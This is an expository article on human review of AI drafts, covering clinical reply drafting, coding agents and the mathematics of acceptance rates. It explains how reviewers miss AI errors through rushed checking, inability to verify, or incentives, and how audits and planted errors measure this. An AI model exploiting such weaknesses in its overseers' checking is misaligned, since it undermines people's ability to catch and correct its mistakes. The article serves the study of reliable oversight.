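# Human review of AI drafts: what accepting, editing and taking over reveal about the limits of AI competence

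## Accepting, editing and taking over: the choices and what they are meant to show

In human review of AI drafts, an AI system prepares a piece of work and a person decides what to do with it before it takes effect. Doctors review replies to patients this way, and programmers review code. People also watch AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser, and step in when they see a reason to. The software usually records what the person did, and each record, here called a trace, may be a click, a changed word or a deleted line. Companies and researchers collect traces in large numbers, and many treat them as evidence of what the AI does well and badly.

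In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, gave some of its doctors a tool that drafts answers to patients' messages. The doctor sees the message, the draft and two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who wrote about a knee that no longer hurt and an elbow that did. The 103-word draft mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy. The doctor rewrote most of it rather than sending it unchanged or starting with a blank reply. The 59-word message the doctor sent kept only the draft's opening sentence, about the knee. It told the patient that without a fall or a blow x-rays would probably show little, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. The message still carried the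 standard notice that part of it was machine-generated, so a tally of clicks would presumably count this draft as used.

### Four choices, and the cases between them

A reviewer can accept the AI's output unchanged or edit part of it. They can also send it back, telling the AI what is wrong and having it try again. If they take over, they discard or interrupt the AI's work and do the task themselves.

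Sending work back is hard to recognise in a log, because a person's second message to an agent may be a complaint or just a continuation of the task. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, includes rules for telling these apart. A message counts as pushback if the person says the agent got something wrong and wants it fixed, stops the agent before it has finished, changes the approach because of what the agent did, or asks a question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices. Giving the next step after the agent finishes one does not count, and neither does adding information the agent could not have had, such as the fact that the client still runs an old database.

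Some products do not offer all four choices. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role they leave to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. A consultant may only be able to comment and wait, so in such a product even a strong objection will look like sending the draft back.

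The elbow reply meets the definition of an edit but is close to a takeover in substance. Another San Diego reply is awkward to classify for the opposite reason. The 160-word draft combined good wishes for a trip to Thailand with an offer to prescribe the dose the pharmacy had in stock, after an appointment to discuss it. The doctor kept the pleasantries and much of the wording, but replaced the offer with a concern about the strength of the dose and a question about side effects. A word count would show much of the draft intact, although the doctor had redone the part that needed medical judgement.

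A reviewer may also open a draft, read it and delete it. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied a similar tool at a Dutch university hospital in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, and suspected that some clinicians had chosen the draft by accident and then deleted it. They therefore separately analysed replies that scored under 10 percent on a measure of word overlap with the draft. More than half of the replies begun from a draft fell into this group. But word overlap cannot detect an idea borrowed in different words. In one exchange, the draft included the fact that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and the advice to send a sample after that. The clinician gave the same figure in other words but advised waiting four weeks. Comparing the two texts cannot show whether the clinician took the figure from the draft or already knew it.

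A person's choice is harder still to classify when they stop an agent partway through a task. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working through 400 web tasks with an agent. They calculated each person's handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent acted again. Someone who operates a difficult drop-down menu and then returns control has done something like an edit, while someone who finishes the task alone has taken over. People stepped in to correct mistakes, but also because they feared an error they could not undo, or because they noticed only when the agent began choosing that they had never said which brand of toothpaste they wanted.

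For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its AI model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of the company's coding agent by reason. In the largest group, 32 percent, people supplied "missing technical context or corrections", a category that combines cases where the agent lacked information with cases where it made a mistake. In another 17 percent, people stopped the agent because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. At least two groups had no complaint about the work: the 7 percent who had received enough help to go on alone and the 7 percent who wanted to do the next step themselves.

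### Adequate drafts and the competence boundary

Determining whether such choices reveal anything about the AI requires a standard that does not depend on what the reviewer did. Here, a draft is adequate if a careful expert with enough time would leave its substance unchanged. The expert must have enough time because a hurried doctor may send a bad draft. Only changes in substance count, since a fussy doctor may rephrase a draft that was already good. The competence boundary separates tasks on which an AI system usually produces adequate drafts from tasks on which it does not.

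That boundary is specific to a particular system in a particular setting. It varies with the task, since a refill request is easier for the model to handle than a message about a new pain. It also varies with the standard doctors use to judge the drafts. Some San Diego doctors liked that the drafts tended to recommend an appointment, but one found this useless because many of the clinic's patients had several illnesses and needed help at once.

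The information given to the model matters just as much. The Dutch hospital's software gave the model the patient's message and selected items from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication and future appointments. A doctor may know things that aren't in the chart, such as whether the patient actually takes the tablets. With that fact in the prompt, the same model might have written an adequate reply.

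The boundary also changes when the model is updated. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people learn where an AI is reliable over many interactions, and developers need to keep updates compatible with what users have learned. An update can improve average performance and still introduce errors where users had stopped checking. Traces from before and after an update therefore describe two different systems.

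*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a closely related idea, the error boundary, for AI systems that recommend an action which a person then accepts or overrides. For a model *h* and a case *x*, the error boundary is the function *f* that assigns to each pair (*x*, *h*(*x*)) the value true if the recommendation is correct and false if it is not. A second function, *m*, represents the person's own view of when to trust the model. Its input is *x*′, the features the person can see, which may differ from the features the model uses. Because the person decides when to override using *m*, overrides are evidence about *f* only to the extent that *m* agrees with it.

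Bansal and colleagues also distinguished sharp error boundaries from stochastic ones. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital has a sharp boundary if it errs on every young patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else, and a stochastic one if it errs on 90 percent of those patients. Real boundaries tend to be stochastic because models simplify, outcomes are partly random, and cases that look identical to the person may differ for the model. The competence boundary is thus a gradient of success rates. A model might draft adequately for 95 in 100 refill requests, 70 in 100 questions about test results and 30 in 100 new complaints. The word "usually" in the definition puts the cutoff somewhere on that gradient, and a hospital could reasonably ask for a far stricter one.

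The slope need not follow human ideas of difficulty either. In an experiment with management consultants, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) observed that tasks of seemingly similar difficulty can fall on opposite sides of the line between where AI helps and where it harms. They call this the "jagged frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and argue that workers can hardly know in advance where the line is, because language models have abilities nobody designed, improve quickly, and produce wrong answers that look plausible. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same pattern as "pockets" of competence and "holes" of high error, which a good average can conceal. A related phrase, "jagged intelligence", comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026).

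Bansal and colleagues define the error boundary by whether the AI's output is correct, while Dell'Acqua and colleagues define the jagged frontier by whether people do better or worse with the AI than without it. A task on which most drafts are wrong could therefore still lie inside the frontier, if workers spot the errors easily and salvage the rest.

### Can do, may do, can do unreviewed

People often confuse what an AI can do, what its users let it do, and what it can do without review. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its ability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult the user before every action. In that case, a log full of approvals and questions reflects the developer's caution.

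Anthropic argues that such a gap exists in practice and calls it a "deployment overhang". The longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, which is some evidence for the gap, because if ability alone set the limit, one would expect a jump at each model release. Anthropic also compares the 45 minutes with an outside estimate that one of its models could manage tasks of nearly five hours. The company concedes that this comparison is weaker, since the estimate refers to how long a human would need and the 45 minutes to how long the agent ran.

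A high success rate is not enough to show that an AI can work without review. If 95 of 100 drafts are adequate, someone still has to consider what the other five would do to a patient. The Dutch hospital did not let clinicians send a draft straight to a patient, whatever its quality. Good reviewed work also doesn't show that the AI could have managed alone, since the reviewer may have contributed part of the quality.

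### The usual measures

Suppose doctors receive 100 drafts of 50 words each. They send 20 unchanged, edit 50 by replacing 15 words in each, and discard 30 and write their own replies instead.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Drafts sent unchanged | 20% |
| Acceptance rate, by button | Drafts used as a starting point | 70% |
| Edit distance | Share of an edited draft's words that the doctor changed | 30% |
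| Survival rate | Share of all drafted words that reached a patient | 55% |
| Override rate | Drafts discarded | 30% |

The same morning's work can yield an acceptance rate of 20 or 70 percent, depending on what counts as accepted. Published figures differ for the same reason. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) studied GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They counted a suggestion as accepted once the programmer had put it into the file, then checked at intervals of up to ten minutes whether it was still there unchanged, or "mostly unchanged", meaning an edit distance below 33 percent. Not accepting a suggestion can also mean different things. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses a separate cancel rate, which counts suggestions that a programmer actively dismisses, for example with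 the escape key, but not those the programmer types past.

Edit distance and message length are common measures for patient messages, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Software researchers often prefer code survival, the share of AI-written code that a programmer keeps. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that 65.4 percent of the agent's code survived when they excluded code the agent had itself overwritten, and 59.4 percent when they counted everything it wrote. Override rate is the natural measure where the AI gives a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, which a person can reject but hardly edit.

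### The inference

Most uses of these measures rest on the inference that reviewers change what is wrong and keep what is right, so their changes show the limits of the AI's competence. Baumann and colleagues, for example, read users' pushback as a signal of where agents fall short. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that acceptance rate can serve for coarse monitoring of a code-suggestion system. Their evidence was a correlation of 0.24 between acceptance and how productive programmers said they felt, which doesn't measure whether the code was right.

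A reviewer's choice can misrepresent the quality of a draft in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an AI's output when it is wrong, so some accepted drafts are bad. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good output. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier research that uses the term more narrowly, to mean that people abandon an algorithm after seeing even small mistakes and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Both tendencies are hard to detect because people who accept a draft rarely say why. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classes signals inferred from behaviour as implicit feedback, which is easy to gather unobtrusively but ambiguous.

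The inference does hold under some conditions. Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong only about one describable kind of object, such as small circles, workers gradually learned to override it on those objects and trust it on the rest, so their overrides came to show where it was wrong. When the AI was also occasionally wrong about other objects, the share of workers choosing correctly stayed close to half. The workers also learned after every object whether they had been right, which a doctor answering messages seldom does.

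## Theory: what can be inferred from an acceptance rate

On Bansal and colleagues' simulated assembly line, overrides became evidence of where the AI was wrong because five conditions held. The workers looked at the objects, could learn to tell good advice from bad, and were free to act on what they saw. Their pay depended on whether the advice was right, so they had little other reason to override it. They also saw the AI's advice on every object, not just a selection.

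An acceptance rate from a hospital or a software team supports conclusions about the AI only if the same five premises hold there: the reviewer reads the draft, can tell good work from bad, acts on what they find, bases the decision on quality, and sees a representative sample of the tasks. Any one of these can fail on its own.

### Five ways for the inference to fail

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a review system at Cigna, an American health insurer. An algorithm flagged claims in which the patient's diagnosis was not on the list approved for the test, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They could presumably have judged whether a patient with bone pain needed a vitamin D test (an outside reviewer later decided that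 one such patient did), but former employees said nobody opened the file. Cigna called the description incorrect. The algorithm only matched claims against a list, but if it had been a language model, we could infer just as little about its competence from agreement reached in 1.2 seconds.

Inspecting a draft doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise its mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a computer-operating agent. Participants who inspected the usual display of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, offers an explanation. Some work is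 easy to check, such as a solution that can be substituted back into an equation. Where no such check exists, verifying the work takes the same competence as doing it. A student who can state the formal definition of a limit but can't use it may also struggle to check an AI's proof that uses it.

At naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, an algorithm predicted how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. According to STAT's *Denied by AI*, employees raised concerns about patients who obviously still needed care, but the company set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and staff who departed from the prediction risked dismissal. UnitedHealth told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that it does not use the algorithm to decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, staff and algorithm agreed closely because of the target.

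People also take over from an AI that is working well. Some users in Anthropic's data did so because they wanted to do the next step themselves. Such a user may have followed the agent closely and found nothing wrong, but a log that records every takeover as a failure would include this one.

Finally, some of the AI's decisions may never reach a reviewer. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) works through an invented conference with 1,000 submitted papers. Three AI reviewers pick out 200, and human experts read only those and accept 120. The example defines a good paper as one the experts would accept, so their 60 percent acceptance rate exactly measures the share of the AI's picks that are good. But anywhere from none to all of the 800 unread papers could be good, so the AI may have found anything from 13 to 100 percent of the good papers. This is a form of the selective labels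 problem, which also affects studies of overrides. Similarly, if a clinic switched on its drafting tool only for refill requests, the acceptance rate would not measure how well the tool drafts replies to other messages.

### The acceptance formula

Suppose the sample is fair. Let *q* be the share of adequate drafts and *f* the needless-change rate, the share of adequate drafts that the reviewer changes or rejects anyway. The letter *h*, which stood for a model in Bansal and colleagues' notation, is now the detection rate, the share of inadequate drafts that the reviewer changes or rejects. Reviewers accept a fraction 1 − *f* of the adequate drafts and a fraction 1 − *h* of the inadequate ones, so the acceptance rate is

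*A* = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)

A doctor who doesn't look, one who can't tell and one who isn't allowed to object all have a low *h*, and the formula cannot distinguish them. Changes made for reasons other than quality raise *f*. Solving for the share of adequate drafts gives

*q* = (*A* + *h* − 1) / (*h* − *f*)

Suppose doctors at a clinic accept 90 percent of drafts and needlessly change 2 percent of the adequate ones. If they catch 90 percent of the inadequate ones, *q*, the share of drafts that are adequate, is 0.80/0.88, or about 0.91. Out of 1,000 drafts, they accept 891 of the 909 adequate ones and 9 of the 91 inadequate ones, so about 1 percent of accepted drafts are inadequate. If they catch only 14 percent, *q* is 0.04/0.12, or about 0.33. They then accept 327 of the 333 adequate drafts and 573 of the 667 inadequate ones, so about 64 percent of accepted drafts are inadequate.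 The acceptance rate is 90 percent in both cases and in every row below.

| Detection rate *h* | Needless-change rate *f* | Adequate drafts *q* | Bad drafts among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 83% | 9% |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | 33% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0% | 100% |

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which is the equation for *q* written with different symbols. The reviewer corresponds to the test, and accepting a draft corresponds to a positive result. The test's sensitivity, its chance of a positive result on a true case, is 1 − *f*, and its specificity, its chance of a negative result on a non-case, is *h*. The last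 column of the table is (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*)/*A*, which follows from the textbook formulas for predictive values in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

As Edwards and colleagues explain, a test that is equally likely to be positive for cases and non-cases gives no information about prevalence. For drafts, when *h* equals *f*, the reviewer changes good and bad drafts equally often, so *A* is 1 − *f* whatever the AI's quality. The observed rate does rule out some combinations. If doctors accept 90 percent of drafts and are better than chance at telling good from bad, they must catch at least 10 percent of bad drafts and needlessly change at most 10 percent of good ones, but *q* could still be anything from 0 to 1.

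When *h* is low, the estimate of *q* is imprecise even if *h* and *f* are known exactly. With 1,000 reviewed drafts, the estimate is accurate to within about 2 percentage points if the doctors catch 90 percent of bad drafts, but only to within about 15 points if they catch 14 percent.

If *h* and *f* stay constant, a rise in a clinic's acceptance rate *A* over time means that *q* has risen. But acceptance can also rise because doctors catch fewer bad drafts. Suppose that 80 percent of drafts are adequate throughout and *f* stays at 0.02, but as doctors tire, the share of bad drafts they catch falls from 90 to 40 percent. Acceptance then rises from 80 to 90 percent.

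Comparing acceptance rates between tasks is even riskier, but locating a competence boundary requires it. Suppose 95 percent of refill drafts are adequate and doctors catch nine in ten of the bad ones, while 70 percent of drafts about test results are adequate and doctors catch one in ten of the bad ones. With *f* at 0.02, acceptance is 93.6 percent for refills and 95.6 percent for test results, so the task with worse drafts has the higher acceptance rate. If *Ascertaining Learning* is right that easy checks are missing where the AI is most useful, such differences in *h* should be common.

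### Ways to find the missing numbers

One observed acceptance rate is not enough to determine three unknowns. Researchers can measure *h* by planting errors, because they then know which drafts are bad, and can measure *f* using drafts they know are good. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did both in *EduPanel*, using an AI that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. They replaced some of its scores with others at least two points away, without telling the 12 experts reviewing them. After screening, they could compare the experts' reactions to 26 planted errors with their reactions to 80 scores within a point of the reference answer.

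Airport X-ray machines routinely plant errors by projecting images of guns and bombs onto real baggage, and record whether the security officer reacts. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one airport caught 88 percent of these images. But when 51 officers examined a sample of them, they rated 34 percent as containing a visible artefact or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer who recognises the fakes may score well without being good at finding weapons.

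Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. Mixing in 50 extra displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, made the students miss fewer Ts in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted displays. A hospital that planted wrong doses might therefore make its doctors better at catching wrong doses but learn little about how often they miss other mistakes.

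In a blind audit, an expert with enough time judges a random sample of drafts without knowing what the first reviewer did. The audit gives *q* directly, and comparing the expert's verdicts with the reviewer's choices gives *h* and *f*. It can also cover work that no reviewer saw. In Chang and Zhang's example, judging 192 of the 800 unread papers is enough to estimate the number of missed good papers to within 50, with 95 percent confidence.

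They also derive a bound without an audit, using the overlap between AI reviewers. Of the 120 good papers found, 30 came from the first AI reviewer alone, 30 from the second alone and 6 from just those two. If each of these two is at least as likely to pick a good paper the other picked as one the other missed, the AI reviewers together missed at least 30 × 30/6 = 150 good papers and found at most 44 percent. This assumption, which an audit does not need, can fail when AI reviewers specialise in different subjects.

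Audits require more checks as the AI improves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves this for audits of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the margin of error must shrink in proportion to the error rate, the number of checks grows at least with the inverse square of that rate, so halving the error rate means about four times as many checks. Small validation samples also make estimates of disease rates imprecise. Edwards and colleagues correct a raw HIV rate of 5.3 percent among 225 pregnant women to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

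Later outcomes can replace the expert if they are known for a large enough share of cases. At Cigna, an independent reviewer ruled on the vitamin D test seven months after the patient had it, but the company expected only 5 percent of people to appeal.

If drafts are assigned to reviewers at random, all reviewers face the same *q*, so differences in their acceptance rates must come from the reviewers. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* applies this idea to radiologists, whose rates of diagnosing pneumonia vary widely. Nearly random assignment of cases makes it possible to separate this variation into differences in skill and differences in preference, such as a greater willingness to risk a false alarm. Skill seems to account for much of it. Random assignment alone is not enough to determine *q*, because each further reviewer adds one equation and two unknowns. A clinic would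 also need audits or outcomes.

All of these methods, and even calculating *A*, require a record of what the AI wrote and what the reviewer changed. The digital-rights group EFF objects that Draft One, a tool that drafts police reports, doesn't record which words the AI wrote and which the officer added.

### When light checking is rational

Suppose careful reading takes a doctor one minute and catches 90 percent of bad drafts, and each bad draft that goes out leads to 30 minutes of extra work later. If one draft in ten is bad, a minute of reading saves 2.7 minutes on average. If one in a hundred is bad, it saves only about 16 seconds, so the doctor would do better to skim. Careful reading is worthwhile when (1 − *q*) × *h* × harm is larger than the time reading takes, where 1 − *q* is the share of drafts that are bad and *h* is the share of those that reading catches. Light checking, often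 called rational inattention, is therefore reasonable when errors are rare, harm is small or reading takes a long time.

The harm in this calculation is what the reviewer expects to suffer, which may be much smaller than the harm to a patient or customer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review is rational for programmers, even those who mean to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. It also cites experiments in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

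If a doctor stops reading and accepts everything, *h* and *f* both fall to zero, and *A* is 100 percent whatever the value of *q*. Acceptance is thus least informative on tasks where the AI is usually right, because checking is least useful there. The doctor probably stopped reading after a long run of good drafts, so the decision to stop is evidence about the drafts the doctor did read, but not about later ones. If an update made the model worse the following month, the acceptance rate would stay at 100 percent.

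Paying people to review AI output carefully gets harder as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to spend on review. In a simple case, the AI errs with probability *p*, and a worker who spends effort *e* catches an error with probability *e*, at a personal cost of *e*²/2. If the worker earns *R* for each correct result, they choose *e* = *Rp*. To keep the worker catching half the errors, the employer must pay 5 units per correct result when the AI errs 10 percent of the time, and 50 units when it errs 1 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rare, though it can grow more slowly than in this example.

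Their remedy is to plant errors in a fixed share of tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. The worker's effort then depends on the bonus and the share of planted errors, and no longer on how often the AI itself errs. This works only if workers can't tell the planted tasks from the rest.

The economic result builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation might rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged. The same summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. An experiment by Dell'Acqua, described in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, gives the basic worry some support. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé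 and followed its recommendations blindly, while recruiters with a worse one stayed more alert.

Money may not be enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity, and that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, as Becker and colleagues' students did. So *h* can fall as *q* rises, even when reviewers are motivated.

### Models of when a person should step in

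The simplest rule sends a case to a person whenever the AI's confidence is below some threshold. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) studies how to set that threshold for a given budget of reviews. It assumes that the AI's stated probabilities are accurate and that human reviewers are always right. With perfect reviewers, *h* = 1 and *f* = 0 in the acceptance formula, so *A* = *q*. Assuming perfect reviewers simplifies the mathematics, but it also removes the difficulty of interpreting an acceptance rate.

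Learning to defer allows for experts who make mistakes. It trains a classifier, which gives an answer, together with a rejector, which decides for each case whether to use that answer or ask a human expert. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) describes the rejector as a meta-classifier that determines which inputs are suitable for the classifier. If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. The expert may well be more likely to be right, since they probably know things the classifier does not, as *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out.

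This dividing line is different from the competence boundary. A case that the AI gets right 95 percent of the time goes to the doctor if the doctor gets it right 97 percent of the time. A case that the AI gets right only 40 percent of the time stays with the AI if the doctor gets it right only 30 percent of the time.

The rule is easy to state but hard to train directly, because the number of mistakes doesn't change smoothly as one adjusts the model. Mozannar and Sontag solved this for problems with many possible answers in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their method gives every possible answer a score and adds one more score for deferring. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) explains that one part of the training objective raises the score of the true answer, and a second part raises the score for deferring, but only on cases where the expert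 was right. The method is guaranteed to be consistent, meaning that the scores that minimise this smoother objective also minimise the number of mistakes.

Training therefore requires the true answer and the expert's own answer for each case. An acceptance doesn't establish that the draft was right or show what the doctor would have written without it.

Deferring hands over a whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide the case into parts and ask which parts a person should judge, a choice they call dispatching. In their application an AI scores a research paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and novelty, and a person judges only a few of them. A statistical model then combines the AI's scores with these human judgements to predict the average score that the paper's reviewers gave. Tan and colleagues measure error by its square. For the simplest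 version of their rule they also assume that the relationship is linear and that every paper gets the same selection of aspects. For a single aspect, the rule is to choose the one with the largest value of

*β*² × Var(*H*⊥)

Here *H*⊥ is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores cannot predict, Var is its variance across papers, and *β* measures how strongly that part bears on the final score. If an AI always scores clarity two points too high, its scores constantly differ from people's, but subtracting two corrects them, so there is no need to ask a person.

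Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When asked directly for a verdict, GPT-5-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Combining its ten scores with human judgements on three aspects gave predictions that were off by an average of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten aspects without the AI. The rule always chose the same three aspects (the rigour of claims and evidence, originality, and significance), so in practice it was a fixed list. Choosing the two aspects where the AI and humans were expected to disagree most gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than the rule's choice did. Heavy editing may therefore be a poor guide to where people are needed, since it is a sign of disagreement, which may come from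 a constant, correctable bias.

These figures are probably optimistic, because a language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from those same reviews. When Tan and colleagues predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still gave between 88.7 and 94.5 percent of the improvement from all ten. The rule also never chose ethics, which fewer than 4 percent of the reviews discussed. Tan and colleagues recommend always sending such aspects to a person. They also recommend giving a random share of papers a full human review, because otherwise no one would examine the AI's errors on the remaining aspects.

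A person supervising an agent must also decide when to take over and for how long. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, start from the idea that an agent's errors come in clusters, because a mistaken belief about a project can lead to further mistakes. They found tentative support in recorded coding sessions, where knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones. Their model assumes that the supervisor sees every error at once, that checking makes one error less likely to lead to another, and that human control is more reliable but costs more. The policy they trained in simulation is more likely to give the human control after a burst of errors and to return it to the agent after a period with few or no errors.

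In runs that began with the agent in charge, the person had control 0.9 percent of the time when errors triggered few further errors, 46.4 percent when the triggering was twice as strong, and 73.6 percent when it was three times as strong. The fixed cost of human control mattered about as much. When Yan and colleagues raised it from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline and left the agent unchanged, the person's share of control fell from 76.0 to 13.7 percent.

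## Timing studies: when editing costs more than rewriting

For a reviewer, the main drawback of taking over a draft is the time it takes. A doctor reading a poor reply will probably correct it if that is quicker than starting again, so the choice depends on the doctor's writing speed as well as the draft's quality.

Suppose a doctor takes 10 minutes to write a reply, 2 minutes to read a draft, and 15 minutes to change all of it. Changing everything takes longer than writing because the doctor must find each fault and fit new words to old ones. Suppose also that editing time is proportional to *s*, the share of the draft that needs changing. Once the doctor has read the draft, the 2 minutes of reading don't affect which option is quicker. Editing takes 15*s* minutes and writing takes 10, so editing is quicker when *s* is below 10/15, or about 67 percent.

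But the draft saves time overall only if 2 + 15*s* is less than 10, so *s* must be below 8/15, or about 53 percent. A draft with 60 percent to change takes 11 minutes to read and edit. Once the doctor has read it, editing is faster than starting over, but writing without the draft would have taken only 10 minutes.

A colleague who would take 15 minutes to write the same reply should edit any draft that is not completely wrong, and saves time whenever less than 87 percent of the draft needs changing.

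| Share to change | Reading and editing | Faster writer (10 minutes alone) | Slower writer (15 minutes alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 min | Edits, saves 5 min | Edits, saves 10 min |
| 50% | 9.5 min | Edits, saves 0.5 min | Edits, saves 5.5 min |
| 60% | 11 min | Edits, loses 1 min | Edits, saves 4 min |
| 80% | 14 min | Rewrites, loses 2 min | Edits, saves 1 min |
| 100% | 17 min | Rewrites, loses 2 min | Either, loses 2 min |

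This assumes that both doctors edit at the same speed. If the slower writer is also a slower editor, and needs 22.5 minutes to change a whole draft, the take-over point is back at 67 percent. The take-over point depends on the ratio of a person's writing time to their editing time.

A draft that needs 40 percent of its text changed is clearly inadequate, yet both doctors would edit it rather than rewrite it. Doctors therefore start taking over only well beyond the competence boundary, and the exact point varies by doctor. Someone who saw only a log of takeovers would think the AI was less capable when the faster writer used it.

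### Trying the AI first

Before opening a draft, the doctor doesn't know how much of it needs changing. If half of all drafts need 10 percent changed and the other half are useless, opening them takes the faster writer 7.75 minutes per reply on average, so it is still worthwhile. OpenAI researchers applied a simpler version of this calculation to much longer jobs. For the benchmark described by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The cost analysis covers 220 of the tasks. In the simplest case, an expert has the AI try once, reviews the result and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

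*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the expert takes to review its output, and *H* is the time the expert would take to do the task alone. The win rate *w* is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the AI's work to the human's. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent and took about 4.5 minutes per task, so the expected total time *T* is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5 percent, and trying it first would have slowed the expert to 0.87 times the normal speed.

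With these averages, trying the AI first saves time once its win rate reaches about 28 percent. Even an AI that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its work.

The formula leaves out editing and counts a full 404 minutes of work for every rejected result, which is probably too pessimistic. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar", which suggests that a reviewer could have used or improved it. In other respects the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that the review catches every failure, and its review times come from graders who had a human expert's version to compare with, which a reviewer at work would not have. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which experts said made up about 3 percent of GPT-5's losses.

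Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the time for an expert who keeps sending the work back until it is good enough. The expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*, or about 291 minutes for GPT-5, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone. They think this overestimates the time, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review faster the next time. But the calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same 39 percent chance of success. If GPT-5 nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, sending the failures back would mostly waste another 109 minutes.

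### Measuring translators' effort

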